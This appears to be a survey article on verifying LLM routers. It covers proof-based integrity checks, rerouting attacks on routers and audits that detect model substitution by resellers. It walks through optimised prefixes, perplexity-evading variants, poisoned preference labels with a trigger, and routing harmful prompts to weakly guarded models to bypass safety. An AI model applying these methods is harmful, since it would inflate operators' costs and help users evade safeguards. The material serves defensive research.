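# Security of verifiable inference when queries are routed among multiple models

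## How queries are routed and what a client needs to verify

A large language model (LLM) router is a service that connects clients to providers, the parties that run the models. A client can be a chatbot, a coding assistant or any other program. It sends a query to the router, which chooses a model or a provider, forwards the query and returns the answer. Routers are also called gateways, relays or API routers. *VERIROUTER* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites usage figures from OpenRouter, one of the largest routers: more than 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) a month, over 10 million users and over 500 models.

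The main reason to route queries is cost. Using a frontier model for a simple factual question wastes money, while a small model may fail at a hard one. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes routing as a way to match the expense of the model to the needs of the query. Routing can also reduce latency, since a smaller model or a less busy host replies sooner. If one provider goes down or limits a customer's traffic, a router can keep the customer's application available by sending queries elsewhere.

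The client can't see any of this. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) points out that the encryption protecting a client's connection usually ends at the router, so the router's operator can read and change everything that passes through. The operator also writes the logs used to explain and bill for each decision, so a client that doubts an answer can check it only against the operator's own records.

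### From client to provider and back

Yao and colleagues divide query handling into three steps. The client first sends a request, R_c, which is the conversation so far as a list of messages, each with a role (such as "user") and content.

The first step is model selection, in which the router picks a model M from those its providers offer. The second is request rewriting, in which the router turns R_c into R_m, the request that the model receives. R_m is sometimes identical to R_c, but routers commonly add hidden system instructions, tool descriptions, retrieved passages, or formatting that a particular provider expects. The third is response relay, in which the provider runs the model on R_m and returns a response Y, which the router passes to the client.

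Much of the rewriting is useful, and some of it is unavoidable. But an operator cannot easily let clients check its work by publishing the data behind model selection and the text its router adds to requests, because both are commercially valuable and competitors would see them too. Verification therefore has to give the client evidence about all three steps while keeping that material private.

### Who chooses what

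Four arrangements are in common use, and they leave the client with different things to check.

In the simplest form of routing, the client names the model and the router only picks a provider to run it. Under its published default rule, OpenRouter moves providers with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds to the back of the queue, then chooses among the cheapest of the rest with probability proportional to the inverse square of price. A provider that charges $1 per million tokens is nine times as likely to get the first try as one that charges $3. Requests that call tools follow a different default, which ranks providers first by the quality of their tool calls. Even when the client names the model, the version that runs can vary by provider. OpenRouter warns that some providers serve more heavily quantized versions, with the weights stored at lower numerical precision, and that these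 underperform the same model hosted elsewhere.

In the second arrangement, the router also picks the model. An OpenRouter client requests this by entering "openrouter/auto" in place of a model name. The client can restrict the choice to certain model families and set a value from 0 (always the most capable model) to 10 (the cheapest), with 7 as the default. OpenRouter's *Auto Router* page describes the goal as using efficient models for simpler work and stronger ones where they are worth using. The response includes the name of the model that answered, but the router supplies that name.

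The third arrangement is fallback, a switch to another model or provider after the first attempt fails or is refused. OpenRouter switches between providers of the same model automatically, but users must opt in to switching between models because that changes which model answers. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* page, any error can trigger a switch between models by default, including downtime, rate limits, a moderation flag or a conversation too long for the first model.

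Fallback rules restrict the order of events as well as the destination. In Wang and Tian's example, a contract requires a request to start at route A and lets it move to route B only after a retriable failure at A, such as a timeout. A timeout at A followed by success at B satisfies the contract, but the router violates it by going straight to B or by moving to B after a failure that the contract does not list. In all three cases the client gets an answer from B, an allowed destination, so it needs a route record to tell them apart. This record shows, for each query, which models and providers the router tried and which one answered.

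The provider may also route queries internally, behind a single model name or endpoint. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) documents this for Amazon Bedrock and several other platforms. A query can also pass through several layers of routing. On OpenRouter, the automatic router chooses a model, OpenRouter then chooses a host for that model, and the host may do its own routing.

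### Two ways to select a model

When the router picks the model, a common rule is similarity search over reference queries, and Yao and colleagues build their verification scheme around it. The operator collects reference queries in advance and labels each with the name of a model suited to it. An encoder, itself a small neural network, turns each reference query into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar vectors. The vectors, model names and links between neighbouring entries make up the semantic index, I. When a client's request arrives, the router encodes it with the same encoder and searches for the closest references. The models named in those references are the eligible models, meaning the ones the router's stated rule permits for this query, and the router may use any of them.

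Comparing a request with every reference would be slow for a large index, so routers use approximate methods. Yao and colleagues' system, VeriRouter, uses Hierarchical Navigable Small World search, which arranges the references in a layered graph, with few entries at the top and all of them at the bottom. The search starts at a fixed entry in the top layer and keeps moving to the neighbour closest to the request until no neighbour is closer than the current entry. It then drops one layer and repeats. In the bottom layer, it keeps a shortlist of the best entries so far and explores their neighbours, stopping when no remaining candidate could improve the list. It returns the best k entries on the list.

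Because the search is approximate, its settings affect which models count as eligible. Yao and colleagues compared a full-precision search with a version that stores each coordinate in 16 bits. The two agreed on about 92% of the eligible models when each returned five references, and on about 96% when each returned fifty. The set of eligible models is therefore well defined only after the operator has fixed one index and one search configuration.

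The other common rule uses a learned score that estimates how difficult a query is, or how much a stronger model would help. RouteLLM, a research router that Moslem and Kelleher describe, chooses between one strong, expensive model and one weak, cheap one. Its developers trained it largely on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and it estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer to a query. The operator sets a threshold, and queries that score above it go to the strong model. With more than two models, a typical rule picks the model i that maximises q_i − λc_i, where q_i is the predicted accuracy of model i on the query, c_i is its predicted cost, and λ is the weight given to cost.

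A verifier can check a similarity search by checking lookups and comparisons in a fixed table, but checking a learned score means checking that a neural network ran correctly, which is itself a problem of verifying inference. Similarity search may give up little in quality. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) attributes to Li (2025) the argument that a well-tuned nearest-neighbour router already matches the best learned ones. Similarity search also takes little compute, since the decision relies on compact vectors and needs no full model run (*Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing*, 2026).

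Neither rule is guaranteed to choose well. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White et al., 2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 queries. None of them beat a baseline that picked at random between two well-chosen models at the same average cost, and the worst fell more than 10 percentage points short. The paper also measured how closely the chosen model's strength tracked the query's difficulty, on a scale from −1 to +1, and no commercial router exceeded +0.20. The paper is a preprint from Fastino Labs, a company that built its own router for the comparison, and it covers only single-turn queries. Its results still affect how much verification is worth to a client, because a router can follow its published rule exactly and send a hard question to a weak model.

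### The tools of verification

Most of the defences combine a few cryptographic and hardware tools. The simplest is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. For a good hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, so matching hashes are strong evidence that the data match.

A commitment is a short published value that binds its owner to hidden data, so the owner cannot later change the data unnoticed. The owner typically hashes the data together with a fresh random number, so that outsiders cannot test guesses about the data against the published value. A router can commit to its semantic index this way while keeping the index private.

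A digital signature shows who vouched for a message. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if the message has been changed. A serving certificate is a provider's signature that ties a response to the request received and the model named.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. In routing, the statement might be that searching the committed index with the client's request returns a reference attached to model M. The client checks the proof without seeing the index or the search's path through it.

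Another option is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a hardware-isolated area whose code and memory the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The protection depends on the chip's design and its maker. Wang and Tian exclude both physical attacks and attacks on the processor's internals when they go beyond what the chosen hardware is claimed to resist.

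Remote attestation lets an outsider check what an enclave is running. The hardware signs a statement containing a hash of the code loaded into the enclave, called the measurement. The client compares this with the measurement of code it trusts. Wang and Tian stress that a measurement identifies the program but not the route it chose for a particular request.

The last tool, a black-box audit, needs no cooperation from the service. The auditor only sends test queries and compares the visible answers with those expected from the advertised model. Wang and Tian cite audits that reported deceptive claims about models at third-party services. The evidence is statistical and covers only the test queries, so an audit cannot certify an individual answer.

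### The integrity condition

Yao and colleagues state what a client should be able to verify about one routed query as a single condition:

∃ R_m : Sel(M; R_c, I) ∧ R_m ∈ T(R_c) ∧ Y = M(R_m)

The client needs to verify that the selection rule, applied to its request R_c and the index I, permits the model M. It also needs to verify that M produced the answer Y by running on some request R_m that is a permitted rewrite of R_c.

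The first part depends on whether the model can change between turns. If the router selects a model for each turn of a conversation, M must belong to the eligible set for that turn's request. If the client has chosen to keep one model for the whole session, only the first turn needs a search, and on every later turn M must be the model the client accepted at the start.

In the second part, T(R_c) is the set of rewrites that the rule allows. Under VeriRouter's version, the router must keep every client message, with its role and content, in the original order. It may insert whole messages before, between or after them, and it may attach text fragments to the beginning or end of a message. Everything it adds must come from banks of text that it committed to in advance. The router can still make a poor choice from these banks. For example, an approved instruction to answer briefly would pass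 even where a brief answer leaves out something important.

The third part makes most sense as a claim that M received R_m and returned Y on a particular occasion, rather than as an equation, because language models usually sample their words at random and can give different answers to the same request. The request that passes the rewriting check in the second part must also be the one the model processed in the third. Otherwise, a router could pass the check with an innocent rewrite and send the provider a different one. The client never sees R_m and learns only that a suitable one exists, which keeps the router's added text private.

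The condition does not cover whether the index and the text banks form a good policy. Yao and colleagues leave that to an independent auditor, who inspects the private material and signs the public commitments to it. VeriRouter then uses zero-knowledge proofs and a serving certificate to show that the condition holds for each query.

### One medical query, three failures

Suppose a client sends this request: "My father takes warfarin. Can he take ibuprofen for his back? List the risks before you advise." The references nearest to it in the router's index all point to a specialist medical model, so a cheaper general model is ineligible.

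The router can select the wrong model, violating the first part of the condition, while still satisfying the other two. For example, it might send a query to the cheap model when the rule requires the specialist, but add only approved text, return the answer unchanged and truthfully name the cheap model in the response. The second and third parts hold because the named model did run on a permitted rewrite. The client can read the model's name, but without the index it cannot tell that the rule required the specialist.

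If the router instead puts the specialist's name on the cheap model's answer, the named model is eligible and the rewrite is still permitted, but the third part is false because the specialist did not produce Y. This is substitution: serving a different model from the one advertised or billed. The router saves the same money in both cases, but they require different evidence. Under substitution, the answer would lack a valid signature from the specialist's provider, whereas in the earlier case the cheap model's provider could honestly sign it.

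In a rewriting failure, the router faithfully chooses the specialist and relays its answer, but changes the client's request in a way that isn't permitted. For example, it might delete "List the risks before you advise" or add an instruction to recommend a sponsor's painkiller. The specialist runs correctly on the request it received, and if its answer leaves out the risk of bleeding, the client will take the omission for an ordinary mistake by the model.

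The relay can also fail when the model stays the same. For example, the specialist might receive a proper request and reply that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, but the router removes the warning before passing the reply on. The model was eligible and the rewritten request was sound, but the client received an altered version of the model's output.

Verifiable inference is the family of methods that give evidence that a specified model computed a given output from a given input. In each of these cases, a router could use it to give the client a flawless proof that some model ran correctly on some input. The cheap model did run correctly. The specialist also ran correctly in both of its cases, although the router doctored the request in one and cut the warning from the output in the other. The proof cannot establish eligibility, because it contains nothing about the selection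 rule, and it cannot establish that a rewrite was permitted unless it ties the model's input to the client's request. Even the third part needs more than correct computation, because the evidence has to identify the model as M, the input as R_m and the output as the exact text that the client holds. The evidence must also belong to this query and not to an earlier one, so the VeriRouter client attaches a fresh identifier to every request and checks that it comes back under the provider's signature.

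### Who may be dishonest

Each defence rests on an assumption about which parties will cheat, and the evidence it produces is only as good as that assumption.

- The client may be the curious party. Yao and colleagues assume that it follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct the index and the router's added text from the evidence it receives, which is why they need zero-knowledge proofs. Their guarantee covers the evidence only. A client that sends many queries and notes which model answers each one can still infer something about the routing rule.

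- The router is the main suspect in most of this work. It can gain by paying for a cheaper model than the one it bills, by favouring affiliated models or by inserting sponsored content. VeriRouter allows it to deviate in any way at all three steps. Wang and Tian split the router in two: they distrust the part that handles accounts, forwarding and stored records, and they trust a small program inside an enclave to choose routes and handle the plain text.

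- The provider may run a different model from the one it names. A serving certificate does not help here, since a signature proves who made a claim and leaves open whether the claim is true. VeriRouter assumes honest providers, and Wang and Tian put a compromised provider outside their analysis. A client that distrusts the provider needs black-box audits, proofs of the inference itself, or attested hardware at the provider's end.

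- The router and the provider may cheat together. The provider can then sign whatever the router asks for, including a certificate for a model that never ran. Yao and colleagues rule this out by assumption, on the ground that independent providers have reputations to protect. Where one party controls both, they say, the client needs another anchor for its trust, such as remote attestation, audits backed by enclaves or zero-knowledge proofs of inference. A provider that routes internally falls under this heading without any conspiracy, because the same company chooses the model, runs it and signs the result.

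## Queries written to change the routing decision

A query can go to the wrong model even when the client, the router and the provider are all honest. A router chooses a model based on the query's text, so anyone who controls part of that text can influence the choice. The attacker may be a client who wants better answers than it pays for, or an outsider whose words end up in the client's request, such as the author of a web page that a chatbot retrieves. These attacks exploit the routing rule, which the router still follows exactly.

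### How added text moves a score

A learned router gives each query x a score S(x) and compares it with a threshold τ:

R(x) = strong model if S(x) ≥ τ, weak model otherwise

The operator sets the threshold τ on a sample of expected traffic so that a chosen share of queries, perhaps half, goes to the strong model. Suppose τ is 0.5 and a simple question scores 0.3. An attacker can get the question sent to the strong model by adding text that raises the score of the whole string by 0.2, without making the question any harder.

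Adding text to a query can change its score because the score is a learned function of features that accompanied difficulty in the training data. Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) found in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router* that high-scoring queries tend to be long and to share a formal structure with instruction-like wording. Added text can supply these features without changing the task. Similarity search is also vulnerable because added text changes the query's vector, and so changes which references are its nearest neighbours.

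Router scores follow query difficulty only loosely, even when nobody is attacking. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) sorted queries by category and counted how many each router sent to a strong model, GPT-4o, rather than a weak one, Mistral-7B. One router sent every simple maths question to GPT-4o. Another sent 64% of them there, but only 7% of programming problems from the interview-practice site LeetCode. That pattern fits a router that reacts more to a query's subject than to its difficulty.

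### The first rerouting attacks

The problem got its name in January 2025 from Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*. They call any system that coordinates several LLMs a control plane, and routers are one kind. The operator of a control plane has a policy about how it should use the models. A typical policy caps the strong model's share of q queries at ε:

(1/q) Σ_j 1[query j goes to the strong model] ≤ ε

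A control plane has integrity if adversarial queries cannot make it break its policy. An attacker who only wants to run up an application's bill can send any text, but one who wants good answers cheaply must add text that changes the routing without making the reply worse. Shafran and colleagues describe the second case as arbitrage. If an application charges X per query and the strong model costs a larger amount, Y, when bought directly, each successful rerouting saves the attacker Y − X at the application's expense.

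The attack puts a short sequence of tokens in front of the query. To find one, the attacker starts with an arbitrary sequence, tries random replacements for one token at a time, and keeps whichever version scores highest. Running this search with no query attached produces a single sequence that works in front of almost any query. The search took about half an hour for the slowest router tested, on a machine with one graphics processor. Plain instructions telling the router to treat a query as complex did not work well, so the attack depends on the search.

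Shafran and colleagues attacked four routers from RouteLLM. The first compares a query with past queries and weights their results by similarity. The second uses matrix factorisation, which learns a vector for each model and scores how well that vector matches the query's. The third is a small BERT text classifier, and the fourth is a fine-tuned LLM that rates the query. They set each router's threshold to send about half of the queries to the strong model, then measured the upgrade rate, which is the share of queries originally routed to the weak model that the added text moved to the strong one.

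In the white-box setting, where the attacker knows the router's algorithm and parameters, upgrade rates ranged from 73% to 100% across the four routers and three benchmarks. The sequence never downgraded a query, so the attacker can attach it to every query without guessing which model the router would otherwise have chosen.

In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't know the target router and optimises the attack against a surrogate, a different router trained on similar data. The attack still transferred to the target, but less consistently. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, upgrade rates ranged from 16% to 82% depending on the pair of surrogate and target routers.

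The added text did little damage to the answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 44–50% to 63–67% because more of the problems reached the better model. Scores barely changed on the other two benchmarks, where the two models performed about equally well. In some replies, the model mentioned the jumbled characters in the query and then answered it anyway. Shafran and colleagues attribute this to LLMs being more robust to noisy input than routers are. Routers also have little room to become more robust, because a scoring model that is expensive to run reduces the savings that justify using it.

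### Routers whose rules are secret

Keeping their routers secret did not protect the commercial services that Shafran and colleagues attacked in late 2024, but results differed widely. At Unify, sequences built for the open-source routers upgraded 79% to 91% of queries and raised the cost of a 72-query test from $0.13 to between $0.21 and $0.23. At NotDiamond, which already sent 82% of ordinary queries to the strong model, the attack upgraded only 15% to 21% of the rest. At OpenRouter, which then chose among three models, nine of the forty sequences sent every query to GPT-4o, at more than eight times the original cost, and the others had no effect. These services have changed since, so the figures are better evidence that attacks transfer than of any service's vulnerability today.

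The later *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines several routers into a surrogate that mimics the hidden router, then uses it to optimise text appended to the query. They report significantly more routing to expensive models on several open-source and commercial systems. Their targets included OpenRouter and the automatic mode of OpenAI's GPT-5. To build the surrogate, an attacker needs a limited number of queries to the target and some sign of which model it picked. A verifiable router can hardly hide its choice, because a client must be told which model answered before it can check that claim.

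Lin and colleagues scored a collection of queries with their own routers, asked GPT-4o what the highest-scoring ones had in common, and turned the answer into generic opening sentences. This required neither optimisation nor access to the target. When simple questions began with these sentences, the LLM-based router sent 69% of them to the strong model, the matrix-factorisation router 37% and the similarity router 30%. These rates include any questions that would have gone to the strong model anyway. The average rise in the score avoids this problem and puts the routers in the same order, at 40, 24 and 15 percentage points.

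### Poisoned ratings

RouteLLM is trained on human votes from public platforms where anyone can vote, so an attacker could poison the training data. Lin and colleagues simulated this by taking the 10% of training queries with the clearest preference for the weak model, adding a fixed meaningless phrase (the trigger) to each, and relabelling them as queries that need the strong model. A router trained on this data learns to associate the trigger with the strong model. At run time, the attacker adds the trigger to any simple question to have it routed to the strong model.

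The LLM-based router sent 98% of questions containing the trigger to the strong model, and the matrix-factorisation router sent 86%. Accuracy on clean queries fell by 4.8% for the LLM-based router but only 0.2% for the matrix-factorisation router, so ordinary testing would have trouble exposing the attack on the latter. A three-token trigger never worked on the similarity router, and a 25-token trigger worked only 1.3% of the time.

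| Router type | White-box added text, upgrade rate on MT-Bench / MMLU / GSM8K, in Shafran and colleagues | Black-box added text, success rate in Lin and colleagues | Poisoned ratings, success rate in Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted | 100% / 90% / 98% | 30% | 0–1% |
| Matrix factorisation | 100% / 78% / 100% | 37% | 86% |
| BERT classifier | 100% / 100% / 100% | not tested | not tested |
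| Fine-tuned LLM | 73% / 95% / 94% | 69% | 98% |

The poisoning experiment simulated an attack by directly altering a tenth of the selected data. Placing that many votes on a busy platform without being noticed would be much harder. The attack still matters for verification because any labels poisoned before the operator publishes a commitment to the router's data are fixed along with the rest. An auditor who inspects the data before then may miss them, since each bad label looks like an unusual opinion about which answer was better.

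### Who gets hurt

In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three harms. They tested the four RouteLLM routers with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral-8x7B as the weak one.

Whoever pays for the models bears the inflated cost. The answers stay as good or get better, so the client has no reason to complain and may be the attacker. Existing attacks are most effective at inflating cost. On nearly every benchmark, they succeeded against the LLM-based router in 100% of attempts.

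In an attack that degrades answers, the attacker intercepts an honest client's difficult query and adds text that sends it to the weak model. The client's loss in accuracy depends on the gap between the two models. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o got 58% of the GSM8K problems right and Mixtral 14%, while on MMLU they scored 73% and 60%. The client cannot easily tell whether a poor answer came from bad routing or an ordinary mistake.

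The third harm is a safety bypass, in which a malicious user gets a harmful request routed to a model with weaker safeguards. On 250 harmful prompts, the attack success rate was 10.4% against GPT-4o and 76% against Mixtral. A service that puts a well-guarded model behind a router is therefore only as safe as the least guarded model an attacker can reach. Zhang and colleagues cite press reports that this happened to GPT-5, where a short phrase asking for a fast reply moved a harmful request to a cheaper and less secure model. Such a phrase is much simpler than the optimised sequences, although plain instructions failed against the RouteLLM routers.

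Some harmful requests reach the weak model even when nobody has altered them to change the routing. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* ran AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, through several routers and found that most of the prompts went to the weak model, where attacks succeed more often. One router sent only 10% of them to the strong model. A harmful request can be short and simply worded, so a router trained to save money may not classify it as difficult.

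### Filtering hostile queries

The optimised sequences look like gibberish, so an obvious defence is to flag queries with high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. With a suitable cut-off, Shafran and colleagues caught 97% of the altered queries aimed at the similarity router and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones.

Then they changed the attack. In place of the highest score alone, the search now maximised

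S(c‖x) − α·|PPL(c) − ρ|

where c is the added sequence, x the query, PPL(c) the sequence's perplexity, ρ the typical perplexity of normal queries and α the weight on matching it. The same filter, at the same cut-off, now caught none of the altered queries in the example they tested. Across ten sequences per router on GSM8K, the filter's average ability to rank an altered query above a normal one was 0.66 to 0.71, where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. On the other two benchmarks it was 0.50 to 0.55. The disguise did cost the attacker something. Against the similarity router on GSM8K the upgrade rate fell from 98% to 70%, and against the LLM-based router on the open-ended questions of MT-Bench it fell from 73% to 51%. Filtering made the attack weaker, then, but far from useless.

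An operator could have another LLM judge or paraphrase each query before routing it. Shafran and colleagues consider this impractical because it adds a model call to every query, and paraphrasing can make the final answer worse.

Zhang and colleagues propose RerouteGuard, a small detector that screens queries before they reach the router. It is trained on pairs of queries labelled as matching (both normal or both attacks) or mismatched (one of each), so it learns what separates the two groups. It pairs each new query with several known normal queries, judges whether each pair matches, and takes a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues report that it caught every existing rerouting attack and flagged fewer than 2.5% of normal queries on average.

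These good results may not hold once an attacker optimises against the detector. The perplexity filter also looked nearly perfect until that happened. False alarms also matter when attacks are rare. Suppose a router handles a million queries a day and one in a thousand is hostile. A detector that catches all 1,000 attacks and wrongly flags 2.5% of normal queries raises about 26,000 alarms, of which 96% are false.

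The operator also has to decide what to do with a flagged query. Sending it to the weak model stops an attacker who wants to inflate costs, but lets an attacker who wants weaker safeguards reach that model by making a query look suspicious. Sending it to the strong model stops the second attacker but lets the first inflate costs in the same way. Rejecting it avoids both problems but turns away honest clients when the flag is wrong.

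### What calibrated guarantees cover

Some routers have a mathematical guarantee about their decisions, usually from a family of methods called conformal prediction. The operator tests the router on calibration queries for which each model's performance is known, then uses the results to choose a threshold that provably limits average harm.

Suppose the operator wants at most 5% of queries to go to the weak model and get an unacceptable answer there. It has 999 calibration queries. Lowering the threshold τ sends fewer queries to the weak model, so it also causes fewer failures, but it costs more. The operator picks the highest τ that satisfies

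(failures on the calibration set + 1) / (999 + 1) ≤ 0.05

which allows 49 failures. The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the next query, in case it goes wrong. The chance that a new query goes to the weak model and gets an unacceptable answer is then at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration sets and new queries. The guarantee holds for a finite sample, and it doesn't require the scores to be accurate. A router with poor scores gets a lower threshold and saves less money.

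Researchers have applied this idea to several kinds of routing. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) studies a lightweight gate that reads only the input and decides whether a simpler model may replace an accurate one. The gate is meant to control how much worse the simpler model does. In *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the threshold divides work between a primary model and a more conservative guardian, which can be another model or a human expert, and limits how often errors or safety violations occur in the long run. *RACER* (2026) calibrates a set of acceptable models for each query, similar to the idea of eligible models.

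All such guarantees need the new query to be exchangeable with the calibration queries, meaning that their joint probability would be the same in any order. Hostile queries break this condition because the attacker writes them to land on a particular side of the threshold. A change in traffic can also break it without an attacker. When Shafran and colleagues took a threshold set on general chatbot conversations and applied it to MMLU and GSM8K, about 98% of the queries went to the strong model instead of the intended half. The limit is also an average over all traffic, so a 5% failure rate could come entirely from medical questions.

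These guarantees also assume that the operator honestly computes the threshold from a fair calibration set and applies it to every query. If the operator calibrates one threshold and runs another, or picks easy calibration queries, the theorem is still correct but doesn't apply to the deployed router. A proof that the router followed its committed rule could rule out the first kind of cheating, but it would not solve the exchangeability problem.

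### A valid proof of a manipulated decision

The first part of the integrity condition, Sel(M; R_c, I), means that the selection rule permits model M for the client's request R_c and the router's index I. A rerouting attack changes only R_c. The router runs its search on the altered request and the search returns M, so Sel(M; R_c, I) is true. A zero-knowledge proof system is meant to let an honest router prove true statements, so the router can produce a valid proof for the manipulated decision as easily as for any other.

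Suppose the client who asks whether a father on warfarin can take ibuprofen also pastes in a leaflet from a website. The website's author has padded the leaflet with text that pulls the request's vector towards references about shopping, which are assigned to the cheap general model. The router chooses that model, adds only approved text and relays the answer unchanged, and the provider signs truthfully. Every check passes, even though the wrong model has answered a question about a dangerous drug interaction. The proof establishes that the router followed its rule, but not that the rule leads to sound decisions when someone writes the input to exploit it.

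The proof would still expose an interceptor who added text between the client and the router, because the client would check the proof against the request it sent. It would also expose a router that didn't follow its own rules. Shafran and colleagues had to drop a fourth commercial service, Martian, from their tests because it appeared to send queries to the same model whatever list of models the user supplied. In a dispute, the operator could use a valid proof to show that it followed its rule, and the parties could then examine the text of the request. In the arbitrage case, though, the client receiving the proof is the attacker, and the operator, who bears the loss, learns nothing from it.

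One reply is that the operator should commit to a more robust rule, such as similarity search, but the evidence for it is mixed. Lin and colleagues found it the most resistant, and VeriRouter can already prove similarity searches. In white-box tests by Shafran and colleagues, however, the similarity router failed at least 90% of the time. Sequences built for the matrix-factorisation router, without any knowledge of the similarity router, also rerouted 82% to 100% of the similarity router's queries. The two studies used different data and different kinds of added text, which may explain the gap. RouteLLM's similarity router also weighs past queries differently from VeriRouter's nearest-neighbour lookup, so neither result carries over directly. There is better evidence that similarity search resists poisoning, though it comes from one study.

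A commitment helps by letting the operator prove things about a rule without publishing it, which denies the attacker white-box access. It is unclear how much this helps. Against the LLM-based router, Lin and colleagues measured 77% attack success with full knowledge and 69% without. A commitment can also slow the response to a new attack, because changing the index requires a new commitment and, in VeriRouter's design, a new signature from the auditor.

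The operator could also put a detector such as RerouteGuard inside the committed rule. The proof would then show that the detector ran and accepted the query. If the attacker has found text that makes both the detector and the router give the wrong output, the proof would still verify, even though both outputs are wrong. Producing the proof would also take more computation, because the detector is a neural network.

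Limiting spend works better, but only against inflated cost. A fixed budget caps the loss whatever the attacker writes. However, honest clients share that budget. Suppose a router adjusts its threshold to keep the strong model's share of queries at 50%, and hostile queries that always reach the strong model grow to 20% of traffic. Only 30 of the remaining 80 percentage points can now go to the strong model, so the share of honest queries it answers drops from 50% to 37.5%, and some of the honest clients' harder questions get weaker answers. Shafran and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each user, which would confine the damage to the attacker's own account, but they add that an attacker can get around this by opening new accounts, in the extreme case one per query.

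The more dependable protection is to limit how much a query's text can affect routing. If a client keeps one model for a whole session, only the first request can influence the choice, so a document that arrives on a later turn can't switch the model. A client or operator can also allow only models with adequate safeguards for the application. A manipulated query can then still waste money or get a weaker answer, but it can't reach a model without those safeguards, and a proof of model selection can show that the router followed the restriction. The restriction gives up some of the savings from routing, because it excludes cheap models with poor safeguards even from the many queries they could have answered safely.

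## Substituted models and what outside tests can detect

Restricting a router to models with adequate safeguards helps a client only if the model named in the response is the one that ran. A single answer rarely reveals a substitution, so researchers look for it with black-box audits. These audits clearly show that some services behave differently from the official model, but it has been much harder to establish that a different model is the cause.

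### Evidence from live services

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs". These services resell access to proprietary models, including in countries where the developers don't offer it, and don't document where they send queries. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model sold by one service).

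Researchers tested 24 endpoints with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of chosen queries and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of them, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two services sold GPT-5 but returned answers that matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Another endpoint advertised GPT-4o-mini, but its answers matched Qwen2.5-7B. Three more endpoints matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from that model's known answers.

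Random errors by the tool can't explain so many failures. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly rejected honest endpoints 3% of the time, which would produce about one failure among 24. But the researchers had set up the trial's six endpoints themselves, and a live service may add instructions or use settings that the trial did not include. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and one sold as GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. These two may be mistaken matches, since a reseller has no obvious reason to supply a more expensive model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues say that a match is evidence of which model ran, but not proof, and that it doesn't establish the operator's intent.

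Passing the fingerprint test doesn't guarantee accurate answers either. At all three services, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its own fingerprint, but its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or reduced to save money. That could harm a client asking about warfarin and ibuprofen as easily as a different model could.

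In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), Lin, Wan and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways with a tool called GateScope. At each gateway, they gave each model 55 questions on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, geography and recent events, asking each question five times for a total of 275 responses per model. The model had to list its reasoning steps and final answer in a fixed format. For each model, they had trained a classifier on responses from the official API to judge whether a new response came from that model, using features such as correctness, number of steps and length.

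For the four models that Lin, Wan and colleagues highlight, their classifiers recognised 96% to 98% of responses from the official APIs. For GPT-5, one gateway scored 97%, the same as the official API, while three others scored 48%, 35% and 13%. A gateway could score 48% by serving GPT-5 about half the time, or by always serving it with a hidden instruction or output limit that stops the classifier from recognising half of the responses. Lin, Wan and colleagues conclude only that such gateways may be sending queries to a different model. Their tests of long conversations were similarly ambiguous. One gateway's GPT-4o often failed to recall details that the official version always recalled, either because a weaker model was answering or because the gateway had silently dropped earlier messages.

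In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added price and time to the comparison. They tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the real model usually got right and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked every question five times at the relay and at the official API, then applied a fixed statistical rule to the difference in accuracy.

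The rule flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time, and the relays were not a random sample. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found no relation between price and lost accuracy across their 24 endpoints. Cheaper relays may well be worse on average, but neither study establishes this.

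Some gaps were too large to dismiss. One cheap relay answered 41% of the Opus questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official API, and was just as far behind when Wu and colleagues retested it 11 to 18 days later. Seven of the 35 relay-model pairs they retested gained or lost a flag. One relay matched the official Astra in the first round but was 25 percentage points behind in the second, while another went from 24 points behind to 3. Wu and colleagues did not run a dedicated retest of the official APIs against themselves, so nobody knows how many flags would have changed by chance. Even so, an audit result can quickly go out of date, because an operator can change its routing the next day.

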